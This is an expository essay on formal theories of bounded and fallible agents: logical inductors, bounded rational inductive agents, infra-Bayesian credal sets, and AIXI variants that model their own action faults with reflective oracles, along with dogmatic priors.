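Logical induction treats the agent's probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true, so a price of 50 cents means a probability of one half. Each day, a deductive process adds newly proved theorems to a list, called $D_n$ on day $n$. A trader is a program that sees the prices on day $n$ and decides what to buy and sell. It must produce its trading strategy in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of $n$. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter presentation of the theory, notes that this particular limit is not crucial.

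If $T_i$ is the trade on day $i$, including the cash spent or received, the trader exploits the market when the set of values

$$\Big\{W\Big(\sum_{i\le n}T_i\Big)\;:\;n\ge 1,\;W\text{ consistent with }D_n\Big\}$$

has a lower limit but no upper limit. Here $W$ is a way of labelling every sentence true or false that agrees with basic logic and with the theorems proved so far. In other words, the trader never risks more than a fixed sum, but its possible winnings grow forever. A logical inductor is a computable series of prices that no efficient trader exploits.

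For example, suppose a market always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share a day. Until the deductive process proves the sentence, the trader could lose everything it has spent. But the proof takes only finitely many days, and from then on every purchase gains 50 cents.

A trader can also profit without knowing whether any particular sentence is true. Suppose the list contains "A or B" but settles neither A nor B. If A is priced at 20 cents and B at 30 cents, ten shares of each together cost $5 and must be worth at least $10.

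The main theorem is that, for any deductive process, some program computes prices that form a logical inductor. Garrabrant and colleagues' program combines more and more traders into a single firm, giving each a budget. On day $n$, it searches for prices at which the firm's trades that day can gain at most $2^{-n}$ dollars, whichever sentences turn out to be true. The firm's total gain is therefore less than one dollar, so it does not exploit the market. If any of its traders could exploit the market, the firm would too, so none of them can.

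Suitable prices exist because each trader's orders must change continuously with the prices. Without this requirement, a sentence such as "this sentence's price today is below 50 cents" would have no stable price. Traders would buy it whenever its price was below 50 cents, since it would then be true, and sell it whenever its price was higher or equal.

Many other results follow from the criterion. The price of every sentence converges, because otherwise a trader could keep buying low and selling high. The limiting prices obey the laws of probability. If a program can quickly write out a series of theorems, the price of the $n$th theorem on day $n$ approaches $1$, even if its proof takes far longer than $n$ days to find. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy coming to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after checking enough of them.

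The price of "this digit is 7" approaches 10 cents for digits far out in π, if no efficient method could find a pattern in them. This is one explanation of the 0.1 in the example.

The theory assumes that the deductive process never makes mistakes, so it mainly covers calculations that are unfinished rather than possibly wrong. But it can be extended to unreliable procedures. Suppose a fast, faulty program prints many digits of π, and slower deduction eventually settles whether each one is right. If 95% are right and no efficient method can identify which, the price of "this printed digit is correct" approaches 95 cents. For digits on which two such programs agree, the price approaches 99.97 cents if their errors are independent and 95 cents if they share a fault. The inductor learns the correct price from the programs' track record, without assuming how their errors are related.

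A logical inductor also learns to expect no change, on average, in its own future beliefs. If it can predict that further thinking will raise a probability, it raises that probability now.

Garrabrant and colleagues describe the algorithm behind these results as "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It uses its resources inefficiently, and it does not decide which questions are worth thinking about, as an agent with ten seconds to factor a number would need to do.

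### Agents that test promises

A logical inductor has beliefs but makes no choices. An agent could try to choose by maximising expected utility under those beliefs, but it would then need to know what would happen if it took actions that it is sure it won't take. The agent with the $5 and $10 bills had this problem.

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, avoid the problem by evaluating only the rewards that an agent actually receives. Their agent faces an endless series of decisions. In each round it picks an option and estimates the reward, which is between 0 and 1. It also has a list of hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and promises a reward. A bounded rational inductive agent meets two conditions:

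- *No overestimation.* In the long run, its average estimate is no higher than its average reward.
- *Coverage.* If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must keep testing it by following its recommendations. The agent may go on rejecting it only if its record, the rewards from these tests minus the rewards it promised, falls without limit.

Suppose that in each round the agent can take a certain reward $x$, which varies, or bet on a remote binary digit of π and receive 1 if the digit is 1. One hypothesis recommends the certain reward and predicts $x$. This prediction is always correct, so the agent's estimate must eventually be at least $x$. Another hypothesis recommends the bet and predicts slightly less than 1/2. If the agent cannot predict the digits, the bet yields at least that much on average, so the estimate must approach at least 1/2. Since the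 agent can't go on overestimating, it must earn the larger of the two amounts. It therefore learns to bet when $x$ is below 1/2 and to take the certain reward when $x$ is above 1/2.

The same test can expose errors that repeat across runs of the procedure for finding digits. Suppose the agent receives 1 for naming a digit correctly, and a hypothesis recommends running the procedure twice, promising 0.9997 whenever the runs agree. If both runs always make the same errors, following the recommendation earns only 0.95 on average. After 100 tests, the total reward is about 5 less than promised, and the shortfall keeps growing. The agent can therefore reject this hypothesis, but not one that promises slightly less than 0.95.

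Oesterheld and colleagues prove that such agents exist by constructing one that holds an auction among its hypotheses in each round. A hypothesis can bid up to the reward it promises, but no more than its current wealth. The highest bidder pays its bid, chooses the agent's action and keeps the reward. Every hypothesis also receives a small allowance, so even one that has lost everything can eventually bid again. If each hypothesis takes time of order $g(t)$ in round $t$, the agent needs only slightly more time, but it cannot itself run in time of order $g(t)$ except in trivial cases.

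The theory also covers decisions in which logical omniscience leads to a contradiction. Suppose the first option pays 1/2, and the second pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the first and 0 otherwise. An agent that knew what it would choose would always prefer the option it was not going to choose. A bounded rational inductive agent learns to take the 1/2, because the second option pays nothing whenever the agent takes it.

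Unlike AIXI, this agent tries to maximise only the reward in the current round. It estimates its own reward but assigns no probabilities to mathematical statements. Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether an added requirement could make its beliefs coherent in the way a logical inductor's are.

### Using a set of probabilities

An agent with limited computation can consider only the hypotheses it has enough computation to use, and these will often not include the true environment. Bayes' rule can still predict nearly as well as the best hypothesis the agent considers, but *Universality of Bayesian mixture predictors* (2016) reports a proof that this fails for some classes of hypotheses. For these classes, every Bayesian mixture predicts worse than the best hypothesis by an amount that grows in proportion to time, while some other predictor does not. This can happen only if the class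 is too large for a prior to give every hypothesis some weight, so it does not affect AIXI's class of programs.

Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel have been developing since 2020, replaces each single probability distribution with a set of them, called a credal set. An agent with a credal set $C$ judges a policy $\pi$ by its worst expected utility over the set:

$$V(\pi)=\min_{p\in C}\,\mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{p}[u]$$

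It then picks the policy that maximizes this value, as if an opponent called Murphy chose the distribution. A credal set can describe only part of the world, for example by requiring every second observation to be 0 and allowing anything in between. The true environment can then belong to the set even if the agent could never simulate it.

In the example with π, suppose the agent knows that a second run either repeats the first result or is independent, but has no idea how likely each is. After two printouts of 7, its probabilities for 7 range from 0.95 to 0.9997. It values a bet on 7 at 0.95, so it takes the certain 0.97 instead. It values a bet *against* 7 at 0.0003, because the worst case for that bet is that the runs were independent. The two bets together are certain to pay 1, but their separate values add to 0.9503. The gap of about 0.05 reflects the agent's ignorance about its procedure,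 which a single probability cannot represent.

The main guarantee is a regret bound, which limits how far the agent's total reward can fall below what it could have guaranteed if it had known from the start which credal set was correct. Appel and Kosoy published such bounds for robust decision-making in 2025. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) claims that infra-Bayesian agents do better than classical RL agents in the worst case.

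The guarantee gets weaker as the set gets wider. If the agent allowed every probability from 0 to 1 for 7, it would value both bets at 0, whereas a logical inductor would value them at about 0.1 and 0.9 before any printout.

### Missing probability as ignorance

AIXI's probabilities for the next percept can add up to less than 1, because some programs in the universal mixture stop producing percepts. One can interpret the missing probability in a similar way. Researchers have usually treated it as the chance that the agent dies.

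In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) say they know of no strong argument that the probability missing from an incomplete distribution $\nu$ matches the agent's chance of death. They propose treating the missing probability as total ignorance about what happens next. They represent this ignorance with a credal set containing every complete distribution that gives each event at least as much probability as $\nu$ does.

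Suppose programs with 75% of the weight predict a prize behind the left door, programs with 10% predict no prize, and the remaining 15% never print another percept. The probability of a prize could then be anything from 0.75 to 0.90. If the agent can also take a safe reward of 0.8, its choice depends on what it makes of the missing 15%:

| Treatment of the missing 15% | Value of the left door | Choice |
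|---|---|---|
| Death, with no further reward | 0.75 | Safe option |
| Ignorance, judged by the worst case | 0.75 | Safe option |
| Ignore the silent programs and rescale the rest | 0.882 | Left door |

Wyeth and Hutter calculate the worst case with a formula called the Choquet integral. For a utility $u$ that is never negative, it is

$$\oint u\,d\nu=\int_0^\infty \nu(u\ge b)\,db$$

The formula adds up, over all levels $b$, the probability that $\nu$ definitely assigns to a utility of at least $b$. The result equals the lowest expected utility in the credal set.

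They prove that this gives exactly AIXI's usual value if rewards are never negative and 0 is a possible reward. The worst possible future is then a reward of 0 forever, which has the same value as death. AIXI's standard value formula can therefore be read as pessimism about an unknown future, without assuming that the agent might die.

The death and ignorance interpretations differ if the lowest possible reward is above 0. In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, action 1 always gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but each time the interaction has a 50% chance of ending before the reward arrives. The weights on successive rewards are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Always taking action 1 is worth 1. If the interaction ending means death, always taking action 2 is worth 2/3, so the agent should choose action 1. If the ending means ignorance and the only possible rewards are 1 and 2,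 the worst case is a reward of 1 from that step on. Always taking action 2 is then worth 4/3, so the agent should choose action 2. A specification that uses AIXI as its benchmark must therefore state what the missing probability means.

For a wide class of utility functions, a program can also approximate the worst-case value from below, raising its estimate as it finds more programs that predict a good result. This is not possible in general under a death interpretation with negative rewards. AIXItl similarly counts only the reward that its finished calculations guarantee. An agent that has to stop early cannot tell a slow program from one that will never print again, so its missing probability also includes calculations it has not finished.

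Wyeth and Hutter caution that ignorance alone does not justify pessimism, and suggest that rescaling the probabilities in a principled way might be better. Wyeth's mixture of computable measures would avoid this choice, because its probabilities always add up to 1.

### What a finite reasoner may still get wrong

A logical inductor can have almost any beliefs for a long time. The logical induction criterion rules out only unlimited winnings by a trader, and no trader can win an unlimited amount in a finite number of days. For example, a reasoner could give every remote digit of π a 90% chance of being 7 for the first billion days, then switch to a logical inductor's prices, and still satisfy the criterion.

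There is also no general way to calculate when the prices will become accurate. Suppose a program could give, for every theorem and every margin of error, a date after which the theorem's price stays within that margin of $1. One could then decide whether any statement is provable by searching for a proof while checking whether its price falls outside a margin after the given date. An unprovable statement's price would eventually do so, because Garrabrant and colleagues prove that it settles below $1. But no program can decide provability for every statement in a theory strong enough to describe computation, so no program can supply the dates. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* also notes that the theory sets no upper limit on what a bounded reasoner can do and gives no usable estimate of how much computation a task will need.

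Even a good reasoner's track record can look bad at a particular time. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a list of sentences divided into groups of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. The sentences in each group are all true if a certain hard-to-compute digit of π is even, and all false if it is odd. A reasoner who can't predict the digits should give each sentence a probability of 50%. But after a group of a billion true sentences, at least about 90% of the sentences so far are true, so the reasoner seems badly calibrated. After the next group, the record may be just as wrong in the other direction.

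For bounded rational inductive agents, part of the guarantee holds after any finite number of rounds. In an example allowance from Oesterheld and colleagues, hypothesis number $i$ receives $1/(n\,i^2)$ in round $n$. The agent's total overestimate never exceeds the total allowance, so after 1,000 rounds it has overestimated its reward by an average of at most about 0.012 per round.

But agents that satisfy the same theorem can take very different amounts of time to discover a better option, depending on the order of their hypotheses. Suppose the first hypothesis on the list recommends an option with a guaranteed reward of 0.4. Another recommends betting on a binary digit of π and promises 0.49, and the rest promise nothing. If the betting hypothesis is second, it has enough allowance to outbid the first by about the fourth round. If it is tenth, it must save its allowance for more than $10^{17}$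 rounds. Until then, the agent never tries the bet and earns 0.1 less per round, on average, than it would by betting.

Oesterheld and colleagues say that no theory could tell an agent how best to spend ten hours of computing on any given problem, or what odds to offer on an unproved conjecture. Regret bounds for credal sets can give a numerical limit on total loss over a finite time, but they do not identify the mistakes that cause the loss. They guarantee a small average loss per step only over a long run.

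To predict a particular reasoner's mistakes, we need details that these theorems leave open, such as the procedure it runs, the order in which it considers hypotheses and the time at which it must answer. In the example with π, the details are the 95% success rate, the even spread of errors and the relation between the two runs. If both runs always make the same errors but the agent believes they are independent, we can predict that it will turn down the certain 0.97 to bet on 7 whenever they agree, and will get 0.02 less on average than if it had taken the 0.97.

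## Letting the agent represent its own faults

An agent that doubts its calculations may still assume it will do whatever it decides. Suppose a robot has to clean up after a nuclear accident, and in some rooms the radiation flips bits in its computer, so it does something other than what it chose. Wyeth, who credits this example to Samuel Alexander, argues that AIXI would never learn to avoid those rooms and would keep going back in, each time planning to behave properly.

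Suppose a shielded room gives a reward of 0.7 per visit. In a radioactive room, cleaning yields 1 and smashing the equipment yields 0. The robot always chooses to clean, but the radiation makes it smash the equipment on 40% of its visits, so its average reward there is 0.6. If the robot's history records what it actually did, 1,000 visits produce about 600 entries where it cleaned and received 1, and 400 where it smashed the equipment and received 0. AIXI correctly learns from these entries that cleaning yields 1. It plans to clean next time, so it values the radioactive room at 1 and returns there instead of choosing the shielded room.

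More visits would not help, because AIXI has no beliefs about its own actions for the evidence to change. Wyeth writes that "deliberation crowds out prediction". AIXI's hypotheses predict percepts and take actions as given, and its formula assumes that it will take the best action at every later step.

### Recomputing what the agent chose

Wyeth describes this kind of fault, which he calls action corruption, with a function $f(a'\,|\,h,a)$. It gives the probability that the body performs action $a'$ when the agent chooses $a$ after history $h$. In the example, $f$ turns cleaning into smashing with probability 0.4 in a radioactive room and never does so elsewhere. If the agent follows the policy $\pi$, an observer sees the corrupted policy

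$$(f\circ\pi)(a'\,|\,h)=\sum_a f(a'\,|\,h,a)\,\pi(a\,|\,h)$$

Wyeth and Hutter's repair is to ignore the recorded actions and work out what the agent must have chosen. If its policy is deterministic, the percepts are enough to do this:

$$a^*_t=\pi(a^*_1e_1\ldots a^*_{t-1}e_{t-1})$$

The policy fixes the first action $a^*_1$. That action and the first percept determine $a^*_2$, and so on up to the present. The agent then plans from this recomputed history, in which it chose to clean on all 1,000 visits and received a reward on about 600 of them. It learns that choosing to clean yields an average reward of about 0.6 in a radioactive room, so it moves to the shielded one.

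The repair treats the radiation as part of the environment. Let $\mu$ be the real environment, and let $\mu_f$ be an environment that takes the chosen action, corrupts it according to $f$ and passes the result to $\mu$. If $\mu$ and $f$ are computable, so is $\mu_f$, and AIXI's mixture therefore already includes it. With its actions corrupted, the repaired agent gets exactly as much reward in $\mu$ as AIXI would get in $\mu_f$. Wyeth calls this agent "hardened AIXI", after the hardening of electronics against radiation.

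Orseau and Ring's agent made the same calculation to detect a false memory. Here a mismatch means that the body did not carry out the action the agent chose, but the record alone does not distinguish this from a false memory.

The recalculation must also be exact. If a robot made a poor choice because it ran out of time, and later recomputed that choice with a faster processor, it would get a different answer and attribute the difference to the radiation. Hardened AIXI therefore handles faults in execution but not in calculation.

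### One mixture for actions and percepts

Another approach is to let the agent predict its own actions. Joint AIXI, the variant that Wyeth and Hutter analysed, uses one universal mixture for the whole history. When it considers an action $a_t$ after history $h$, it reweights each hypothesis $\nu_i$ by how well that hypothesis predicted all the percepts and actions, including $a_t$:

$$w_i(ha_t)=\frac{w_i\,\nu_i(ha_t)}{\sum_j w_j\,\nu_j(ha_t)}$$

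Suppose the robot starts with equal weights on two hypotheses, that it always cleans in a certain room and that it cleans there only 60% of the time. After it has cleaned there ten times in a row, the odds are 165 to 1 in favor of the first hypothesis. If it smashes something there once instead of cleaning, it can rule the first hypothesis out. Neither observation of its own actions would change the weights in AIXI's ordinary mixture, because those weights don't depend on how well a hypothesis predicts actions.

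Joint AIXI's hypotheses do not include the true history, because its actions depend on the whole mixture and are therefore harder to compute than anything in it. Wyeth and Hutter found no useful guarantee about these actions, so their negative result, that joint AIXI fails in an environment that merely copies its actions, assumes the worst possible sequence.

They also proved a positive result for a mixture whose probabilities for the next symbol are rescaled to add up to one. In any deterministic environment, including the copying environment, the probability this mixture gives to the correct next percept approaches 1 whatever the agent does. They think the result probably does not extend to environments that involve chance, but the question is open.

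Joint AIXI would still send the robot back into the radioactive room. It predicts its own actions, but it plans as AIXI does, by assuming it will take the best action at every later step. An agent that can predict its own faults also has to use those predictions when it plans.

### Self-AIXI

*Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau-Moya et al., 2023) introduces Self-AIXI, an agent that does this, although the motive was to save computation. AIXI searches through every possible future at each step. Game-playing programs such as MuZero avoid some of this work by training a network to predict the moves that a search would choose. Self-AIXI relies almost entirely on such predictions.

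It has the usual mixture $\xi$ over environments and a separate mixture $\zeta$ over policies, which learns from the agent's past actions to predict its future ones. Its rule is

$$\pi_S(h)=\arg\max_a Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h,a)$$

Here $Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h,a)$ is the reward the agent expects if it takes action $a$ now and afterwards behaves as $\zeta$ predicts. The agent maximises only over its present action. If the robot has learned that it cleans on 60% of its visits to radioactive rooms, it values entering one at 0.6 and chooses the shielded room instead.

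Catt and colleagues also compared practical approximations of the two agents. The Self-AIXI approximation did better than the AIXI one in three environments and equally well in two.

They prove that Self-AIXI's expected reward approaches AIXI's, but the proof needs two assumptions. One is that Self-AIXI's own policy is among the policies it considers. The other, which they call being "sensible off-policy", concerns how much worse than optimal the agent would do after actions it does not normally take. This shortfall may exceed the average shortfall on its usual path by a factor of at most $1+\alpha$. If the agent could gain less than $\beta$ by improving a single action, its total shortfall is then less than

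$$\frac{\beta}{1-\gamma(1+\alpha)}$$

With a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.9 and $\beta=0.01$, the limit is 0.1 if $\alpha$ is 0 and 0.18 if $\alpha$ is 0.05. If $\alpha$ is 1/9 or more, the formula gives no limit.

### Why self-prediction needs an oracle

Catt and colleagues do not name a class of policies that includes Self-AIXI's own policy. The class of all computable policies excludes it, because the agent's mixtures range over every program and no program can compute them.

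Adding the missing policy to the class does not solve the problem, because it changes $\zeta$ and so can change the agent's policy to one that the class still lacks. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* describes the same loop for two agents that each try to include the other. Realizability requires a class that already contains the best agents defined in terms of it.

A reflective oracle makes such a class possible. Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced the idea in 2015. A program with access to the oracle can toss coins and query whether a given program outputs 1 with probability greater than $p$. The queried program may use the same oracle, and may even be the one making the query.

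*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) points out that such questions can lead to liar paradoxes. A program can ask the oracle whether it outputs 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then do the opposite of what the answer implies. If the oracle always answered yes, the program would always output 0, and if it always answered no, the program would always output 1, so either answer would be wrong.

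The oracle avoids the contradiction by answering at random when the probability is exactly $p$. If it answers by tossing a fair coin here, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, so a random answer is allowed.

This also lets an agent compare actions. In the two-door example, the left door is worth 0.857 and the safe option 0.8. One can write a program that outputs 1 with probability $(1+0.857-0.8)/2$, or about 0.53, and ask the oracle whether that probability is greater than 1/2. If the answer is yes, the door is better. If the two values were equal, the oracle could choose its answer at random, so ties no longer prevent the calculation. The agent is now a program with an oracle, and its hypotheses are all such programs, so they include its own policy.

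The same construction solved an old problem in game theory. Players who learn about each other by Bayes' rule need a grain of truth, meaning that their beliefs give some weight to the strategies the others actually use. But each player's best strategy depends on its beliefs about the others, and for decades theorists knew only small classes of strategies that contained their own best responses.

Jan Leike, Jessica Taylor and Benja Fallenstein gave the first general solution in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, by Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), completed it. Their class of strategies includes every computable strategy and the best strategies for every reasonable prior over the class. In a known repeated game, players with such priors converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium,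 where no player can gain much by changing only their own strategy. Wyeth and colleagues also use the class to build a version of Self-AIXI whose beliefs about its own policy are consistent, a property Catt and colleagues had assumed.

Some reflective oracles are limit computable, which makes these agents limit computable too. Leike proved that exact AIXI is not limit computable, although versions that choose nearly optimal actions are.

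More than one oracle can satisfy the definition. For example, a program can query the oracle about whether its own output will probably be 1, then output 1 if the answer is yes and 0 otherwise. The oracle can consistently answer yes every time or no every time. A specification must therefore state which oracle the agent uses, as well as the agent's prior and utility.

### The robot with an oracle

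Wyeth combines these ideas in an agent he calls self-reflective AIXI. It uses one mixture over actions and percepts, as joint AIXI does, but its hypotheses are programs with a reflective oracle. Like Self-AIXI, it maximises only over its present action and predicts the rest. With an oracle, it matters little whether the agent has one mixture or two, because each option gives every history at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the other does. The choice mainly affects what the agent expects at the start.

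If an oracle program can compute the environment and the corruption function, this agent learns to predict what its body actually does in the situations it meets. The robot would learn about the radiation without a special repair. If the corruption also gives every action at least a small fixed chance of happening, the agent's value estimates become accurate for every action, because it eventually sees the results of actions it would never have chosen.

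Self-reflective AIXI does worse than hardened AIXI if someone crosses the robot's wires so that choosing to clean always produces smashing and the reverse. Hardened AIXI learns to choose smashing. Self-reflective AIXI treats its choice as the action that will happen, so it keeps choosing to clean. Wyeth finds this acceptable because he thinks a decision theory should determine which action the agent wants to happen.

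The agent with the $5 and $10 bills raises a similar question about what an agent should think of actions it is sure it won't take. Self-reflective AIXI gives every finite history a nonzero probability, so it can always calculate what would follow from an unlikely action. Wyeth leaves open what happens to these calculations as the action's probability approaches zero, for example after the agent reads its own source code.

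### Sink or swim

An agent that does not assume it will act well can miss good opportunities. In an example Wyeth credits to a forum user called Diffractor, an agent wants to reach another island but would rather stay put than drown. It is an excellent swimmer, but once in the water it could choose to sink.

Suppose staying gives a reward of 0.5, crossing gives 1 and drowning gives 0. AIXI assumes that after jumping in it will take the best action, which is to swim, so it values jumping at 1 and jumps. A self-predicting agent that gives itself a 40% chance of swimming values jumping at 0.4, so it stays. If it were ever in the water, it would swim, because swimming is worth 1 and sinking 0, but it never jumps and so never learns this.

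Experience on land may not help. Suppose the agent gives 40% weight to the hypothesis that it always takes the best action, and 60% to the hypothesis that it does so everywhere except in deep water. Both hypotheses make the same predictions about everything it does on the island, so nothing that happens there can change their weights.

The example also shows how Self-AIXI can fail the condition of being "sensible off-policy". If staying is final, the agent achieves the optimal value after it stays, but by its own predictions it falls 0.6 short after it jumps, so no value of $\alpha$ satisfies the condition. Catt and colleagues conjecture that the condition holds except in some exotic classes of environments. Wyeth calls it "inscrutable" and says it essentially assumes the conclusion.

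Whether the agent's caution is a mistake depends on how reliably its body can swim. The table compares an agent that would certainly swim with one whose actions in deep water are corrupted, so that it sinks 60% of the time.

| Agent | Expected reward if it would certainly swim | Expected reward if it would sink 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| AIXI, which assumes it will swim | 1 | 0.4 |
| Self-predicting agent that expects to swim with probability 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

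The self-predicting agent's belief is groundless if it has the first body and exactly right if it has the second. It can't find out which body it has if it stays on the island.

If radiation occasionally sent the robot into the water, it would find out by accident whether it can swim. Catt and colleagues suggest extending their work with Thompson sampling, where an agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its weight and acts as if it were true. An agent that did this with hypotheses about itself would jump 40% of the time. If it can swim, it would soon learn that, but with the second body it would probably not survive its first jump.

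### How much self-trust is enough

Wyeth proposed a theorem that would avoid this problem by giving the agent enough initial trust in itself. Suppose the true environment $\psi$ is deterministic, and let $\psi^{\pi_S}$ be the distribution over histories when the agent follows its actual policy there. The agent's beliefs $\xi$ satisfy the condition if

$$\xi(h)\ge(1-\delta)\,\psi^{\pi_S}(h)$$

for every history $h$. This means that the agent gives a weight of at least $1-\delta$ to the true account of itself and its world. The theorem claims that for any margin $\varepsilon$, some small enough $\delta$ keeps the agent's reward within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible. An agent that improves each action separately, and expects to go on doing so, would then do almost as well as one that plans its whole life. But it would not be committed to this belief. If its body began to disobey it, the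 evidence could outweigh the initial trust.

Wyeth has since marked the theorem as broken. His proof replaces the agent's predicted later actions with the best ones, but the agent may undervalue what follows an action it would not take.

In the two-island example, an agent can know its own policy almost perfectly, satisfy the theorem's condition and still earn half of what it could. Suppose its actual policy is to stay, and it gives 99% weight to the hypothesis that describes this correctly. The other 1% goes to hypotheses in which it jumps and then swims with probability 0.4. To estimate the value of jumping, the agent has to suppose that it jumps. Jumping has probability 0 under the 99% hypothesis, so this supposition rules that hypothesis out and only the remaining 1% counts. The agent therefore values jumping at 0.4 and stays. Raising the 99% to 99.9999% would not help, because the hypothesis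 would still be ruled out.

An agent whose actual policy is to jump and swim can be just as consistent. If it gives 99% weight to the correct hypothesis, it values jumping at more than 0.99 and jumps. Both agents predict themselves accurately, and both are right about the water. The oracle's answers determine which of the two the agent is, just as they determine the output of the program that outputs 1 if the oracle answers that it will.

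This fits Wyeth's suggestion that specially chosen "cooperative" oracles might repair the theorem, which he does not think is true as stated. His note about the error was still in place on 25 May 2026, and none of his post titles from late June to mid-August 2026 mentions a repair.

### Agents that predict themselves and one another

Alexander Meulemans, Rajai Nasser and colleagues at Google extended self-prediction to groups of agents in November 2025. Their agents consider "universes", each of which describes both the agent's policy and its environment. What an agent learns about itself can therefore change its beliefs about others, and vice versa.

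This matters most when agents resemble each other. Suppose two copies of an agent each decide whether to cooperate. Each gets a reward of 0.6 if both cooperate and 0.2 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 1 and the other gets 0. An agent that takes its copy's choice as fixed should defect, because defecting gives it more whatever the copy does. An agent that predicts both choices together can treat its own choice as evidence about its copy's. If the two choices match with probability $p$, cooperating has an expected reward of $0.6p$ and defecting has an expected reward of $0.2p+(1-p)$, so cooperating is better when $p$ is above 5/7, or about 0.71.

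Faults make such cooperation harder. Suppose both copies always make the same choice, and each action is equally likely to be chosen. Radiation then independently reverses each copy's action 10% of the time. The actions match with probability $0.9^2+0.1^2=0.82$, so cooperating is still better. If radiation reverses 20% of actions, the probability of a match falls to 0.68, and the agent should defect.

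Meulemans and colleagues show that agents do not need to see each other's code to reason this way. A universe that runs one program twice has a shorter description than one that runs two unrelated programs, so a prior that favours short descriptions already gives weight to the possibility that agents are similar. A robot that finds a flaw in itself therefore has some reason to expect the same flaw in similar robots.

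They define an equilibrium for such agents, in which each agent's policy is the best response to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its actions relate to those of others. They prove that the agents come close to such an equilibrium if their hypotheses include the true universe. To meet this condition, they construct a Reflective Universal Inductor, a predictor whose hypotheses can consistently include universes whose inhabitants use the same predictor. They prove that such a predictor exists and offer it as an alternative to the reflective oracle.

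None of this requires the agents to be reliable. But in the theory, each agent still works out the consequences of its beliefs without error, no matter how often it expects its actions to go wrong.

### Whether an agent with an oracle can be fallible

In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant object that agents with reflective oracles need unlimited processing power, just as AIXI does, and so know every consequence of their beliefs. Such an agent can expect its arm to slip or its copy to make a mistake, but it cannot suspect that its own arithmetic is wrong.

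Wyeth accepts that oracles are unrealistic, but argues that some problems of living inside the world have little to do with limited computation. For example, radiation can flip bits in a computer no matter how fast it is. He considers reflective oracles a reasonable model for agents that reason about others of similar or lower intelligence.

He also acknowledges that such a theory might describe nothing. Any agent inside a universe with limited computation must be limited too. One could consider what happens as the computing power of both the agent and the universe increases, but the answer might depend on which grows faster.

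The corruption function can reproduce the behaviour of many faults besides slips of the arm, because it can depend on the whole history. For example, the agent that underweights evidence by using the square root of the correct odds opens a door only if those odds exceed 16 to 1, while an exact agent needs only 4 to 1. The exact agent would make the same choices under a corruption that replaces opening a door with taking the safe option whenever the odds are between 4 and 16 to 1.

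The two agents would still have different beliefs. After the two reports in the original example, the underweighting agent thinks the left door has a 71% chance of hiding the prize, and deliberately takes the safe option. The agent with the oracle gives the left door its correct probability of 86%. If it does not yet know about the corruption, it chooses the door and then finds that it has taken the safe option instead. Teaching the first agent to square its odds would correct its choices, but the second already has the right odds and needs its choices to be carried out correctly.

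An agent with an oracle is therefore a good model of a reasoner whose actions go wrong, including one that knows they do, but a poor model of a reasoner whose thinking goes wrong. In all these versions of the radioactive room, the radiation can change what the robot does, but not the robot's estimate of how often it does so. A real robot would have to make that estimate on the same irradiated computer, so the radiation could change the estimate too.

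## Telling a fault from a different prior or a different goal

An agent that gives evidence too little weight can behave identically to one that reasons exactly but whose actions sometimes differ from those it chose. An agent with no fault may also behave this way because it started from unusual beliefs or wants something other than what the observer supposes. A specification of a fault has content only if it predicts behavior that these other explanations do not.

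### A prior for every policy

Solomonoff's predictor is not very sensitive to the choice of universal machine, because a different machine changes the bound on its prediction errors only by a constant. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that nothing similar holds for AIXI, and that an unlucky or adversarial choice of machine can make it misbehave drastically.

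One of their examples is the "dogmatic prior". Take any policy $\pi$ that a program can compute. Define an environment $\nu$ that behaves as the universal mixture $\xi$ predicts for as long as the agent follows $\pi$, but gives a reward of 0 forever once the agent deviates. Then give AIXI the mixture

$$\xi'=\tfrac12\,\nu+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

This still gives some weight to every environment in the class, so it is a universal mixture like $\xi$. While the agent follows $\pi$, $\nu$ and $\xi$ predict the same percepts, so its belief in $\nu$ stays at $1/(1+\varepsilon)$, and deviating from $\pi$ is worth at most $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$. AIXI follows $\pi$ whenever it expects more than $\varepsilon$ from doing so.

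Suppose the agent faces the two doors every day, $\pi$ is the policy of always taking the safe option, and $\varepsilon$ is 0.01. AIXI with this prior is 99% sure that opening a door would end all reward. It values opening one at less than 0.01, so it takes the 0.8 every day, whatever A and B report. It never opens a door, so it never learns that opening one would not end all reward, but it has made no mistake in its calculations. Leike later extended the proof to classes of environments that do not contain the mixture itself.

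For an agent with a finite lifetime, every policy is the only optimal one under some prior. Another prior makes all policies equally good, so an AIXI with that prior could do anything without making an error. Under this prior's hypotheses, random bits scramble the agent's actions before the environment receives them.

Requiring that the machine behind a prior and an ordinary machine can each simulate the other with a short program would not exclude all such priors. When $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, the dogmatic machine needs only about seven bits to simulate the original one, and the reverse simulation needs a description of $\pi$, which is short if $\pi$ is simple. As Leike and Hutter point out, the requirement also leaves open which machine to measure from.

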